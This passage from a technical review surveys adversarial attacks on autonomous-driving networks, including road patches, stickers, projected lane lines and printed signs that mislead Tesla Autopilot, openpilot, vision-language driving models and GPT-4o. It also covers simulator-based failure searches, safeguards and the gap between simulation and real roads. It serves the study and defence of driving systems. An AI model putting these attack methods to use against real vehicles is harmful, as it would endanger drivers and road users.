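Steering attacks are harder to stop because the driver has little time to react. A simulated driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of these accidents, while one who needed 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. On ice, with road friction reduced by 75%, the combination of the driver, the command check and emergency braking that used the false distance prevented 18% of accidents from steering attacks, compared with 47% on a dry road.

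The command check added little, probably because a dangerous command, such as accelerating gently towards a stopped car, can be within its limits. Under the combined attack, the driver did much better alone (69.2%) than with the command check (38.3%). The lowest rate occurred without emergency braking, and adding it raised the rate to about 50%. Chen and colleagues nevertheless attribute the weaker results of combined safeguards to emergency braking, which overrides the driver. The conflict seems to involve the command check, although the figures don't show how.

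In runs with false distance data, the neural network that took over prevented nearly all forward collisions, but the car left its lane in 66% of those runs. The network itself received correct sensor data, so its own driving caused the lane departures.

openpilot also had accidents without any attack, in 12 of 120 runs. Ten of them happened in the 20 runs in which the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. Chen and colleagues describe openpilot approaching a curve too fast and running out of room to brake. There was one accident each when the vehicle ahead slowed down and when another vehicle cut in. Some of the accidents in the attacked runs would therefore probably have happened anyway. In four of the six situations, openpilot also came within 0.5 metres of a lane line without an attack, close enough to make the simulated driver intervene. Part of the driver's success may come from correcting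 openpilot's ordinary mistakes.

The simulated driver follows fixed rules and always notices danger, whereas a real driver may be looking at a phone. The attacks were also idealised, because they put false values directly into the network's output instead of using a patch, which could lose its effect in poor light or at an unfavourable angle.

### Separate sensors and a check of the chosen path

A safeguard adds the most protection when it fails independently of the planner. Suppose the planner and the emergency brake each miss a stopped car once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million encounters. But if they use the same image and an attack hides the car in it, both are likely to miss it every time. The Camry's lane departure warning failed in this way.

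Adding another sensor isn't enough if the network combines that sensor's data with the camera's. Continuous blur in the camera images ruined the driving of both TransFuser and InterFuser, although their lidar still worked. InterFuser's safety controller had no independent information because it relies on the same network's predicted map of nearby objects. An independent safeguard needs a separate sensor that can trigger the brakes without going through the network. Chen and colleagues simulated such a safeguard but assumed that its sensor was secure.

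Sato and colleagues propose defending lane centring by comparing the detected lane lines with lidar measurements or a detailed map, but they tested neither. Lidar can recognise lane markings because they reflect laser light differently from asphalt, but in 2021 a suitable unit cost at least $4,000, and driver-assistance cars generally didn't have one. Sato and colleagues consider maps more feasible, though someone has to keep them up to date, and errors in the car's estimated position could cause false alarms. If the car misjudges its heading by 1 degree, a point 30 metres ahead appears about half a metre off to one side. The check has to tolerate errors like that and still catch an attack that needs to move the car only 0.735 metres.

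When a planner chooses from a fixed list of trajectories, a program could then check the choice geometrically. It would move a rectangle the size of the car along the chosen trajectory and test whether the rectangle hits an obstacle or crosses the road edge. If it did, the program would reject the trajectory and try the next one on the list. In the earlier example of a car standing 15 metres ahead, the program would reject the 30-metre trajectory and choose the one that stops after 10 metres.

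Bouzidi and colleagues recommend considering defences at this point but didn't test one. Like UniAD's built-in safeguard, a check here could fail together with the planner if it relied on the planner's own feature map. It would have to get the obstacle's position from a source that the attack hasn't corrupted. Checking only speed and turning would probably miss many attacks, because the list consists of manoeuvres a car can normally perform.

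## Automated search for driving failures in simulators, 2019–2026

Safeguards act while a car is driving. Before a car reaches the road, developers can let a program search a simulator for situations in which the driving model crashes or leaves its lane. Such a search has four parts:

- what may vary, such as the shape of the road or the path of another car
- a simulator, which works out what the car does in each situation
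- a score for how close the car came to failing
- a rule for choosing the next situation from the scores so far

In 2019, Boloor and colleagues used an automated search in CARLA to vary the positions and angles of black lines drawn on the road. The searches below leave the road surface unmarked and change the shape of the road or the behaviour of other drivers. All of them need a graded score because most tests end without a failure. If a search recorded only whether the car crashed, a run in which the car came within 10 centimetres of the lane edge would score the same as any other run without a crash.

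### Bending a road until the car leaves it

Suppose a program draws a road as a smooth curve through nine control points, 25 metres apart, with lanes 4 metres wide. The score for a drive is the smallest value, over the whole drive, of

w/2 − d

where w is the width of the lane and d is the distance from the car's centre to the middle of the lane. If the car never strays more than 0.3 metres, the score is 1.7. Below zero, the car's centre has crossed the lane line. This is a lenient definition of failure, since a car 2 metres wide already touches the line at a score of 1.

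An evolutionary search then works as follows:

1. Generate a dozen random roads that the car can follow, and simulate a drive on each.
2. Copy the roads with the lowest scores.
3. In each copy, move one control point by a few metres.
4. Discard any copy in which the road crosses itself, and simulate the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a score falls below zero.

One of the first roads might score 1.7. Moving its fifth point 4 metres to the left tightens a bend and lowers the score to 1.2, so the program keeps the change. Moving the eighth point makes no difference. Moving the sixth point to the right turns the bend into an S and lowers the score to 0.4, and a slightly larger shift lowers it to −0.1, which is a failure. The program found it without any information about which bends the network handles badly.

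Some tools represent a road by its curvature. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes WOGAN, a tool that needs only five curvature values per road. If WOGAN samples an invalid road, it samples again.

### Pairs of roads on either side of failure

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) used the same lane-edge score in DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of similar roads where the car stays in its lane on one road and leaves it on the other. Each pair marks a point on the border of what the network can do.

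DeepJanus optimises two quantities. It maximises

(distance to the most similar saved pair) − k × (distance between the two roads in the pair)

which favours pairs that are new and whose two roads are nearly alike. It also minimises the product of the two roads' lane-edge scores. Scores of 1.7 and 1.2 give 2.04, and scores of 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.12, which is closer to the border. If one score is positive and the other negative, the pair straddles the border and DeepJanus sets the value to −1, the best possible.

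The program saves these border pairs in an archive. It adds a new pair if that pair differs enough from every saved one. If the new pair is too similar to a saved one, the program keeps only the pair whose two roads are more alike. This prevents the search from reporting the same difficult bend repeatedly.

Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of a steering network with NVIDIA's 2016 design in the BeamNG simulator. Both learned from the simulator's autopilot, which steers using exact road data. The weaker version trained on a single road shaped like a sine wave, and the stronger one on a larger set that included 30 varied roads. To decide which failures mattered, the researchers used American highway guidelines, which set a minimum bend radius of 47 feet (14.3 metres) at the car's speed of 15 mph.

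| Version | Failure roads found | Within the guideline | Too sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 229 | 56 | 173 |
| Stronger | 142 | 1 | 141 |

The stronger version had moderately fewer failures in total, but the difference was larger on roads that engineers would be allowed to build. It failed on just one of those, which met the guideline by 11 centimetres. Each search ran for 100 generations of 12 pairs, or at least 1,200 simulated roads, and the researchers ran ten searches per version. If the table covers all ten, the searches found at most one distinct failure for every 50 roads with the weaker version and one for every 85 with the stronger.

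The weaker version of the network was trained on too few road shapes. Its sine-wave training road had bends with a radius of 10 metres, calculated from the paper's formula, which is tighter than the guideline allows, yet the network still failed on gentler bends of other shapes.

A road that breaks the guideline may still be drivable. The too-sharp roads found for the stronger version had an average minimum radius of 11.4 metres. At 15 mph, such a bend requires a sideways acceleration of about 3.9 m/s², roughly half of what tyres can usually provide on dry asphalt. A human driver would probably slow down, but the network couldn't because it controlled only the steering.

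### Competitions between search tools

Since 2021, software-testing researchers have compared such tools in competitions. Panichella and colleagues (2021) report on one in which five entrants had a fixed time to generate roads on which a simulated car left its lane. According to *Frenetic algorithm excels at SBST Competition!*, a page by the team behind one of the tools, the competition had two settings, which differed in the time allowed, the vehicle and the tolerance for leaving the lane. The competition software measures what percentage of the car is outside its lane, so a car that is 60% outside fails under a 50% limit but passes under a 95% limit. Failure counts from different settings are therefore not comparable.

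*Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) reports that Deeper, one of the five tools, improved considerably on its earlier version when it chose the next road using genetic algorithms, evolution strategies or particle swarm optimisation. Six tools competed against two driving programs in 2023 (*SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track*, 2023), and three did in 2024 (Biagiola and Klikovits, *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, 2024). In both years, the organisers judged the tools on the number and variety of failures they found.

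The next competition addressed the time simulation takes. In *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025), entrants received existing roads and had to pick the ones on which the car would fail. The organisers already had simulation results for all 32,580 roads, in 36 collections. Each tool could learn from 80% of a collection and had to choose from the other 20%. The table gives averages over the collections. The time is simulation time per failure found, apparently in seconds.

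| Tool | Roads chosen | Share that failed (%) | Time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 88 | 38 | 156 |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47 | 124 |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52 | 129 |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54 | 116 |
| DRVN Tool | 14 | 74 | 73 |
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80 | 65 |

In an hour of simulation, ITS4SDC would find about 55 failures, and choosing roads at random would find about 23. Random choice would find that many because more than a third of the roads caused failures, a result of their having been generated by search tools such as Frenetic.

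A tool that selects few roads can miss most failures even if a high share of the roads it selects cause them. An average collection left about 181 roads to choose from, of which roughly 69 caused failures. ITS4SDC found about 55 of these, whereas DRVN Tool, with a similar share, found only about ten. All the tools also learned from roads that the same driving program had already driven under the same settings. The results therefore show that the tools can predict the failures of a known program, but a developer who has just retrained a network needs to predict the failures of a new one. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) reports on another competition in regression testing, the repeated testing of software after changes.

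### Other vehicles as the source of danger

In the road competitions the car drove alone, but other searches keep a real road and change how another vehicle behaves on it. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) does this for planners that use lidar and detailed maps. Its program takes a recorded traffic scene and changes one vehicle's starting state and its acceleration and steering over the following seconds. A bicycle model turns these values into a path. A lidar simulator then removes the vehicle's old laser points, adds new ones, and accounts for what the vehicle now hides from view. The program scores the tested planner's five-second plan for collisions and for its distance from what the human driver did.

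The share of plans that led to a collision rose for all four planners in the study. It rose from 8.5% to 32.0% for P3, which predicts where other road users will be and plans around them. It rose less, from 20.4% to 25.2%, for a network that imitated human drivers, but that network was already the worst on ordinary scenes.

The method of choosing the next test greatly affected how many tries were needed. In a comparison on P3, Bayesian optimisation reached a collision rate of 28.5% with 75 tries per scene, while a genetic algorithm needed 1,600 tries to reach 23.3%. Changing more vehicles at once didn't help much. The collision rate was 33.5% with two vehicles and fell to 26.9% with five, perhaps because it is harder to find several plausible paths that fit together.

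AdvSim is now mainly of historical interest because UniAD and other planners of its generation rely on cameras. To test them, a program has to generate realistic camera images of a manoeuvre that never happened.

### Generated videos of aggressive drivers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, generated such pictures for scenes from nuScenes. Their program picks a nearby vehicle to act as the aggressor. A diffusion model, which has learned from recorded human driving to turn random noise into plausible paths, proposes a batch of paths for it. A simulated steering controller and a bicycle model then work out how the vehicle would actually move along each path. The program looks for the lowest value of

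5 × (time off the road) + 10 × (time in collision) + (distance to the tested car, scaled from 0 to 1)

with small adjustments for when each problem occurs. It copies the best paths, adds noise to the copies, lets the diffusion model turn them back into plausible paths, and repeats this for five rounds. The penalty for collisions may seem odd in a search for crashes. Its purpose is to find a close approach that a planner could survive but might mishandle.

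An image generator draws the scene for all six cameras only after that. Drawing takes almost half of the 14 minutes per scene, so drawing every candidate path would be far too slow.

Xu and colleagues ran four planners, including SparseDrive, another camera-based planner, on 156 generated scenes. As a control, they used the image generator to redraw the original scenes without an aggressor. The table shows the percentage of plans that collided with something within three seconds.

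| Planner | Recorded video | Redrawn video | Redrawn with aggressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.61 | 0.64 | 6.96 |
| VAD | 0.42 | 0.59 | 9.08 |
| SparseDrive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 2.43 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.17 | 0.40 | 3.65 |

The redrawn videos separate the effect of artificial images from the effect of the aggressor. Redrawing alone more than doubled DiffusionDrive's collision rate. With the aggressor added, its collisions were about 9 times as frequent as on the redrawn videos and about 22 times as frequent as on the recorded videos. The largest multiple in the paper, 26.1 for VAD, is relative to the recorded videos and uses an average over three time spans. Relative to the redrawn videos, the same average gives a multiple of 19.

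The scoring formula doesn't use the planners under test, so all four ran on the same scenes and the comparison between them is fair. The team ranked the generated scenes by difficulty and kept the hardest, so the percentages don't estimate how often these planners would crash in traffic.

In some of the failures Xu and colleagues reviewed, the planner wrongly predicted what the aggressor would do. UniAD, for example, predicted that a vehicle on its right would turn right, but the vehicle was overtaking. In others, the prediction was roughly correct, but the planned path still led into the other vehicle.

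These tests were open-loop, so a planner that would have braked half a second later gets no chance to do so.

### A closed loop with an interfering vehicle

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a closed-loop platform that uses recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the MetaDrive simulator and an image generator. The platform runs each traffic segment twice.

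In the first run, all other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the planner drives, and the platform stores the path it takes. A forecasting network trained on real traffic then proposes 32 paths for one of the other vehicles, each with a probability. The platform scores each path by

p × c^a × exp(−b × J)

where p is the path's probability, J measures how jerkily the vehicle would move, and a and b are weights. The value of c depends on when the path would first collide with the tested car's stored path. It is 1 for a collision at the first time step and shrinks by a constant factor with each later step. In the second run, the vehicle follows the path with the highest score while the planner drives again.

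Suppose the factor is 0.9 and both weights are 1. Path A has a probability of 0.10, a jerkiness of 0.2 and a collision at step 11, which gives

0.10 × 0.9¹⁰ × exp(−0.2) = 0.029

Path B is less likely (0.05) and jerkier (0.5), but it collides at step 3, which gives

0.05 × 0.9² × exp(−0.5) = 0.025

The platform picks A, the more natural manoeuvre. If the weight a were 2, the scores would be 0.010 and 0.020, and the platform would pick B. The weights therefore determine how aggressive the test is, and the paper doesn't give their values.

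The image generator draws what the car's cameras would see, twice per simulated second. It receives the positions of lane markings and vehicles, projected into each camera's view, and the previous image, which keeps the weather and the street consistent. It produces each image from noise in only ten steps.

Geng and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD on 500 segments. The driving score here is the average PDM score multiplied by the share of the route completed, so it is not comparable with CARLA's. All values range from 0 to 1.

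| Measure | UniAD, normal traffic | UniAD, interference | VAD, normal traffic | VAD, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-collision score | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| PDM score | 0.721 | 0.430 | 0.674 | 0.446 |
| Route completed | 0.905 | 0.679 | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |
| Segments completed | 0.867 | 0.398 | 0.806 | 0.408 |

UniAD's driving score fell by 48% and VAD's by 45%. Both planners stayed on drivable ground as reliably as before, so the drop came from collisions and the unfinished routes that followed.

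Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the interfering vehicle rather than to image quality, citing an example in which the images look almost real. But they also measured UniAD's object detection score at 18.5 on generated versions of nuScenes images, compared with 37.9 on the real ones. Both traffic conditions used generated images, so poor images alone can't explain the drop in driving performance between them. However, a planner that often misses vehicles will do worse when one is heading towards it, so the drop might be smaller with real images.

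### What the different failures reveal

When an altered image causes a failure, the network has responded to something that should not affect its driving, since the road and traffic are as safe as before. Failures on difficult roads happen with accurate camera images, because the network can't apply what it learned to a new shape of bend. If another driver causes the failure, the planner may have had accurate information about its surroundings and still mispredicted what would happen next.

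A good result on one of these tests is little evidence of how a car will do on the others, and the failures need different remedies. Filtering the image can't correct a false prediction that an overtaking vehicle will turn right. An emergency brake with its own sensor might help in that case, but not on an empty bend, where there is no obstacle for it to detect.

Traffic tests can also cause perception errors, because a vehicle in a new position may hide a pedestrian. In the AdvSim tests, one planner's detection score fell from 81.7 to 72.7. P3's accuracy in locating road users at the current moment fell only from 64.9 to 63.2, although its collisions nearly quadrupled. This suggests that the extra collisions came from mistakes in forecasting or planning, but the accuracy score is an average over the whole scene, so it could hide a large error in locating a single important vehicle.

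### When a test is fair

A crash in a simulator reveals a weakness in the driving model only if the other vehicle's manoeuvre is physically possible and a competent driver could have avoided the collision, since any car will crash if another vehicle drives into it fast enough. *AuthSim* (2025) notes that most methods for generating adversarial traffic focus on raising the collision rate, and that researchers are increasingly concerned about how realistic the scenes are.

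It is easier to check that a vehicle's path is physically possible than that it is realistic. A bicycle model with limits on steering and acceleration rules out cars that slide sideways or stop instantly. A vehicle can obey these limits and still behave as no driver would, so Geng and colleagues also weight each path by its probability in real traffic.

Whether a driver could avoid the crash depends on space and reaction time. Suppose a car cuts in and continues at a steady speed, slower than the tested car by v. If the tested car's driver reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a rate a, avoiding a collision by braking takes a gap of at least

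v·t + v² / (2a)

With a speed difference of 5 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², the minimum gap is 7.1 metres. A cut-in 10 metres ahead is therefore a fair test, but one 5 metres ahead is fair only if the driver can swerve. With the 2.5-second reaction time that Sato and colleagues use for an average driver, the minimum rises to 14.6 metres, so the 10-metre cut-in is no longer fair without room to swerve.

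Wang et al. and Xu et al. use a simpler check and allow a manoeuvre only if the tested car could still follow its recorded path without a collision. This proves that at least one safe path exists. The check works well in open-loop tests, where every plan starts from the recorded path. It doesn't prove that a driver could have recognised the safe path in time, since the recorded driver never had to deal with the aggressor. In a closed loop, the tested car may have left the recorded path before the danger arises.

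Geng and colleagues don't describe checking whether the crashes were avoidable. Their platform selects a path for another vehicle that would hit the car on its earlier course, and that vehicle doesn't give way if the planner reacts. Some of the lost segments may therefore contain unavoidable crashes. The researchers could estimate how many by giving a conventional planner the exact positions of all vehicles and removing the segments in which it also crashed.

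### Duplicate failures

Once a search has found a failure, the easiest way to find another is to change the first one slightly. A thousand failures may therefore come from a single weakness, and fixing it would remove them all. DeepJanus limits this repetition with its archive, but the tester sets how different two roads must be to count separately, and the number of failures reported depends on that threshold.

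Birchler and colleagues calculated the average curvature of the roads each tool chose and found no clear differences between the tools. Average curvature measures how winding the roads are but not how varied they are, since fifty copies of one road would have the same average as the original.

Duplicates also affect the results from generated videos. Xu and colleagues' 156 scenes contain 6,115 test moments, half a second apart. SparseDrive's collision rate of 2.43% corresponds to about 149 plans that lead to a collision, but one dangerous approach lasting two seconds could account for four of them. The number of scenes with at least one collision would better indicate how many separate problems a planner has.

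### Retraining on the failures

Developers can add the failures they find to the training data, as Tian and colleagues did with artificial fog and rain. Wang and colleagues retrained P3 once with difficult recorded scenes and once with scenes from AdvSim. In the AdvSim scenes, the human driver's original path was still free of collisions, so P3 could learn to imitate it. The table gives the percentage of plans that collided within five seconds.

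| Training of P3 | Original scenes | AdvSim scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5 | 32.0 |
| With difficult recorded scenes | 7.0 | 21.1 |
| With AdvSim scenes | 7.3 | 17.7 |

Retraining with AdvSim scenes cut collisions on such scenes by 14.3 percentage points without making ordinary driving less safe. Retraining with difficult scenes from real traffic, which required no adversarial search, cut those collisions by 10.9 points.

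The main paper does not specify whether each retrained planner was tested with a new search or with the scenes already found for the original P3. Reusing scenes would make retraining look better than it is, because a search finds the weak points of one network. Scenes found for P3 caused collisions in only 22.2% of cases on another planner, PLT, compared with 31.6% for scenes found for PLT itself. The retrained P3 might likewise avoid collisions in the old scenes but have new weak points, which only a new search with the same number of tries could reveal.

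## How far the results carry to real roads

A pattern that misleads a network on recorded images endangers a car only if it also works when filmed by a real camera, keeps working as the car moves, and causes an error that nothing else in the car corrects. Researchers have tested few attacks for all three at once. The table lists the most realistic test of each main attack, from least to most realistic.

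| Attack | Target | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Module-wise noise | Planner made of several modules | Altered recordings |
| DERAIL | Planners that choose from a list | Altered recordings, each plan followed for four seconds |
| Bus-shelter and billboard patches | Dolphins, OmniDrive, LeapVAD | Simulator images, answers only |
| Black lines on the road | CARLA's two driving networks | Closed-loop simulator |
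| Adversarial Flow Matching | SimLingo | Closed-loop simulator |
| Blur, strips and ghost objects | TransFuser, InterFuser | Closed-loop simulator |
| Misspelled text | Alpamayo | Closed-loop simulator |
| DeepBillboard, PhysGAN | Steering networks | Printed pattern filmed from a passing car |
| CHAI | GPT-4o, InternVL | Printed signs in front of a small robotic car's camera |
| CAD | Vision-language driving models | Physical vehicle driving a route |
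| Dirty Road Patch | openpilot | Full-size car given stored false lane lines, without a patch |
| Projected lane lines (Phantom) | Tesla Autopilot | Full-size car meeting the attack at night |
| White stickers | Tesla Autopilot | Full-size car meeting the attack |
| Unobtrusive road markings | Tesla Autopilot | Full-size car meeting the attack |

The last three rows of the table are the only tests in which a change in the scene misled a full-size car's own driving software. All three attacks targeted Tesla's Autopilot. The sticker and marking tests used software from 2018, whose network detected lanes but did not plan a path. The most realistic test in the table for the planners, from TransFuser to DiffusionDrive, is a simulator.

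The Dirty Road Patch attack has come closest to a complete test on a marked road, but Sato and colleagues tested it in three separate parts. They drove a simulated car over a long patch, pointed a stationary camera at a small printed one, and fed a real car false lane lines from a file. A patch that fools a stationary camera but stops working at 45 mph would have passed all three tests.

### The same networks in a simulator and on a small car

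An attack that works only in a simulator is an example of what *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls a false alarm, where a car fails in simulation but would not fail in reality. The paper also describes the opposite error, false confidence, where a car passes in simulation but would fail in reality.

To measure either error, researchers have to run the same tests in simulation and in the real world. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) did this in *Mind the Gap!* with a 1:16 scale car and a detailed virtual copy of it. The car drove at up to 5 km/h around an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, without traffic. The team tested three steering networks: NVIDIA's 2016 design (here called DAVE-2), Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained each design twice, once on simulator images and once on images from the real track.

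In normal driving, the distributions of steering commands showed no statistically significant difference between the simulator and the real track for any of the networks. The car's position on the track did differ, and the physical car took a more jagged path with more frequent corrections. The networks' predictions were also less certain on the real track. A tester who compared only steering commands would have wrongly concluded that the simulator matched reality. However, part of the difference in position may come from the measurement. The simulator provides its car's exact position, while on the real track another network estimated the position from camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.

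The attack used one fixed pattern per network, meant to force the car left or right. Software added the pattern to the camera images as the car drove. The team varied the direction, the strength and whether the pattern was active for the whole lap or only near a bend. This gave 12 settings per network, and the car drove one lap with each setting in each world. The table shows how the laps ended.

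| Network | Simulator: completed | Simulator: briefly off the track | Simulator: off for good | Small car: completed | Small car: briefly off the track | Small car: off for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Chauffeur | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Epoch | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The attack caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps and 22 of 36 real ones. On a scale that also counts how early the car left the track, the results were equally severe in 20 settings, worse in the simulator in 16, and worse on the real track in none. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens the adversarial pattern, which is plausible. But most of the difference comes from Chauffeur, and the two Chauffeur networks were trained on different images, so one may simply have been more robust than the other. Training several copies of each network would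 have shown how much such networks vary.

The team also added blur, fog, noise and similar effects to the images, in 285 settings. The effects were equally severe on the real track and in the simulator in 165 settings, worse on the track in 76 and worse in the simulator in 44. In 25 of 86 analysed settings where the simulated car completed its lap, the physical car left the track. In this study, then, the simulator exaggerated the danger from a computed pattern but tended to understate the danger from poor images. The paper's conclusion that developers can test adversarial attacks in simulation alone goes too far, because its attack altered the images after the camera had captured them. A printed pattern would also have to survive printing, lighting and the viewing angle.

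A later experiment looked for the source of the mismatch. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small car of the same family with obstacles on the track and no attacks. They compared four kinds of test:

- a simulated car with simulated images
- the real car with simulated images, which follow its measured position
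- the real car with real images, into which software draws virtual obstacles (mixed reality)
- the real car with real images and real obstacles

The experiment tested an end-to-end network that used NVIDIA's design and was trained only on real images from one room. It also tested a conventional system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. The table gives the number of failed runs in the situations where the results differed.

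| System and situation | All simulated | Real car, simulated images | Mixed reality | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Conventional, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the end-to-end network, the simulator was wrong both times. It predicted a failure that didn't happen in the real world and missed one that did. The simulated car's mechanics were also inaccurate. Given the same steering commands, for example, it turned left in a circle with a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. But using the real car to correct the mechanics made no difference on the bend, whereas using real images removed every failure.

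The conventional system's failures also came from perception errors. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight runs in both worlds.

The network had never seen a simulated image in training, which makes its false alarm on the bend less surprising. Stocco and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate networks for simulation and the real world, but this meant comparing different networks. Neither design fully isolates the effect of the simulator. There were also few runs, so four failures out of eight in both mixed reality and full reality could partly be luck.

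If image differences alone can reverse the result of an ordinary test, they are likely to matter even more for a computed pattern, which depends on fine details of colour and brightness. Mixed reality would be a useful intermediate test for road patches. Software could draw the patch into the live camera images of a real car on an empty track, and the car's response would determine the next view. This would show whether the patch keeps its effect as a real car steers, but not whether the camera would capture a printed copy accurately.

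### From a small car to a full-size one

Scaling up adds its own uncertainty because forces don't scale in the same way as lengths and speeds. If every length grows by a factor of 16, the small car's 5 km/h becomes 80 km/h, a realistic-sounding road speed. On a bend with a radius of 1 metre, the small car has a sideways acceleration of about 2 m/s². The enlarged car would take a 16-metre bend at 80 km/h and need about 31 m/s², three times the acceleration of gravity and far more than ordinary tyres can provide. A small car therefore can't represent how a heavy one behaves near the limit of its grip, or how power steering limits a sudden turn.

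Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Only one asked whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one, though 76 involved full-size vehicles and nine involved small vehicles or robots. Eight of the 235 tested a complete end-to-end driving system. The review covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it leaves out manufacturers' private tests.

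It also recommends running each test both in simulation and in the physical world, and counting all four combinations of passing and failing. This separates false alarms, where the car fails only in simulation and an engineer's time is wasted, from false confidence, where it fails only in the physical world and a dangerous fault could go unfixed.

*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that could run paired tests of this kind under attack. It connects CARLA to physical vehicles and includes 23 digital attacks, 10 attacks that put a computed texture on an object, and driving models such as UniAD, VAD and Dolphins. The paper lists two small laboratory vehicles and several commercial cars, including models from Tesla, Xiaomi and Xpeng. The platform can also record a driver's brain activity, eye movements and interventions. These recordings would be better evidence about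 human reactions than people's responses to the still images that Sato and colleagues showed online.

MetAdv, however, is a three-page demonstration paper and reports no attack results on any vehicle. It also does not explain how the simulated scene reaches the closed software of a commercial car. The platform may still make such experiments easier.

### Fooled detectors in a complete driving system

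Whether a wrong output causes a wrong manoeuvre is easier to study with traffic signs than with lanes, because a car either stops at a stop sign or doesn't. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector would make a complete driving system run them.

Researchers printed attacked signs at full size, placed them beside a road and filmed them from nine distance ranges between 45 and 4 metres. They ran four object detectors on the videos and measured the share of frames in which each detector found the sign at each distance. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match those shares. The remaining detections went to a conventional driving system rather than an end-to-end one. It consisted of an object tracker,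 a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and controllers, including one of the type used in openpilot.

The attacks hid the sign from the detectors in 5 to 71% of cases, depending on the detector and the attack, but the car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks worked mostly at distances where missing the sign did not keep the car from stopping in time. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack on the detector YOLOv3 had an average success rate of 53%, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The car takes nearly 0.4 seconds to cover those 5 metres, enough for about seven frames at 20 per second. With a miss rate of 9.6% per frame, the chance of missing the sign in all seven is less than one in ten million.

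The highest success rate, 71.2% against the detector YOLOv2, is also misleading because it is averaged over all nine distances, including five at which the detector never found an ordinary stop sign either. The same calculation gives 66.4% for the ordinary sign, so the attack added less than 5 percentage points.

The simulation probably overstates the car's safety somewhat, because it treats missed detections as independent. Real misses tend to come in runs, since consecutive images show nearly the same view in the same light. A detector that fails in 60% of frames might fail continuously for a second and then recover. The tracker could keep following the sign through short, scattered gaps but lose it during a long one.

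The failure of the old attacks also doesn't mean the system is secure. Wang, Luo and colleagues identified two weaknesses in how earlier researchers computed the signs. The optimisation ignored the car's braking and the rest of the driving system, and the mix of sign sizes it used didn't match a real approach. A sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If an attacker samples sizes evenly between those seen at 40 metres and at 4 metres, fewer than a fifth of the samples show the sign from beyond 15 metres, where a car travelling at 30 mph has to decide to brake.

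Their redesigned attack, SysAdv, corrected both weaknesses and raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70%, presumably meaning percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused no violations. The result supports Sato and colleagues' approach to the road patch, which also included the car's motion in the optimisation. A low success rate for attacks that ignore the vehicle may therefore be weak evidence about attacks that model it.

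### Printed signs in front of commercial cars

The 2019 paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claims that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, without access to its software. Later tests on commercial cars also covered only one model each, so it was unclear whether such attacks work on cars in general.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose from a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used or which results belong to which car. Two recognised stop signs, three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, and one of these recognised both.

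The team used three published attacks that use printed patches to hide a sign from a detector: RP2, SIB and FTE. The attacks' creators had not released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks and checked them against the published results. They computed each attack on two publicly available detectors and hoped that it would transfer to the cars. They ran 30 tests, one for each combination of three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign.

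The tests took place on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Each car approached the sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, the speed limit there, and repeated the approach three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when its driver would need it, which for a stop sign is before the car reaches it. The cars displayed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign, where the limit begins.

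| Attack | Transfer between research models in the original paper (%) | Tests in which it fooled a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |

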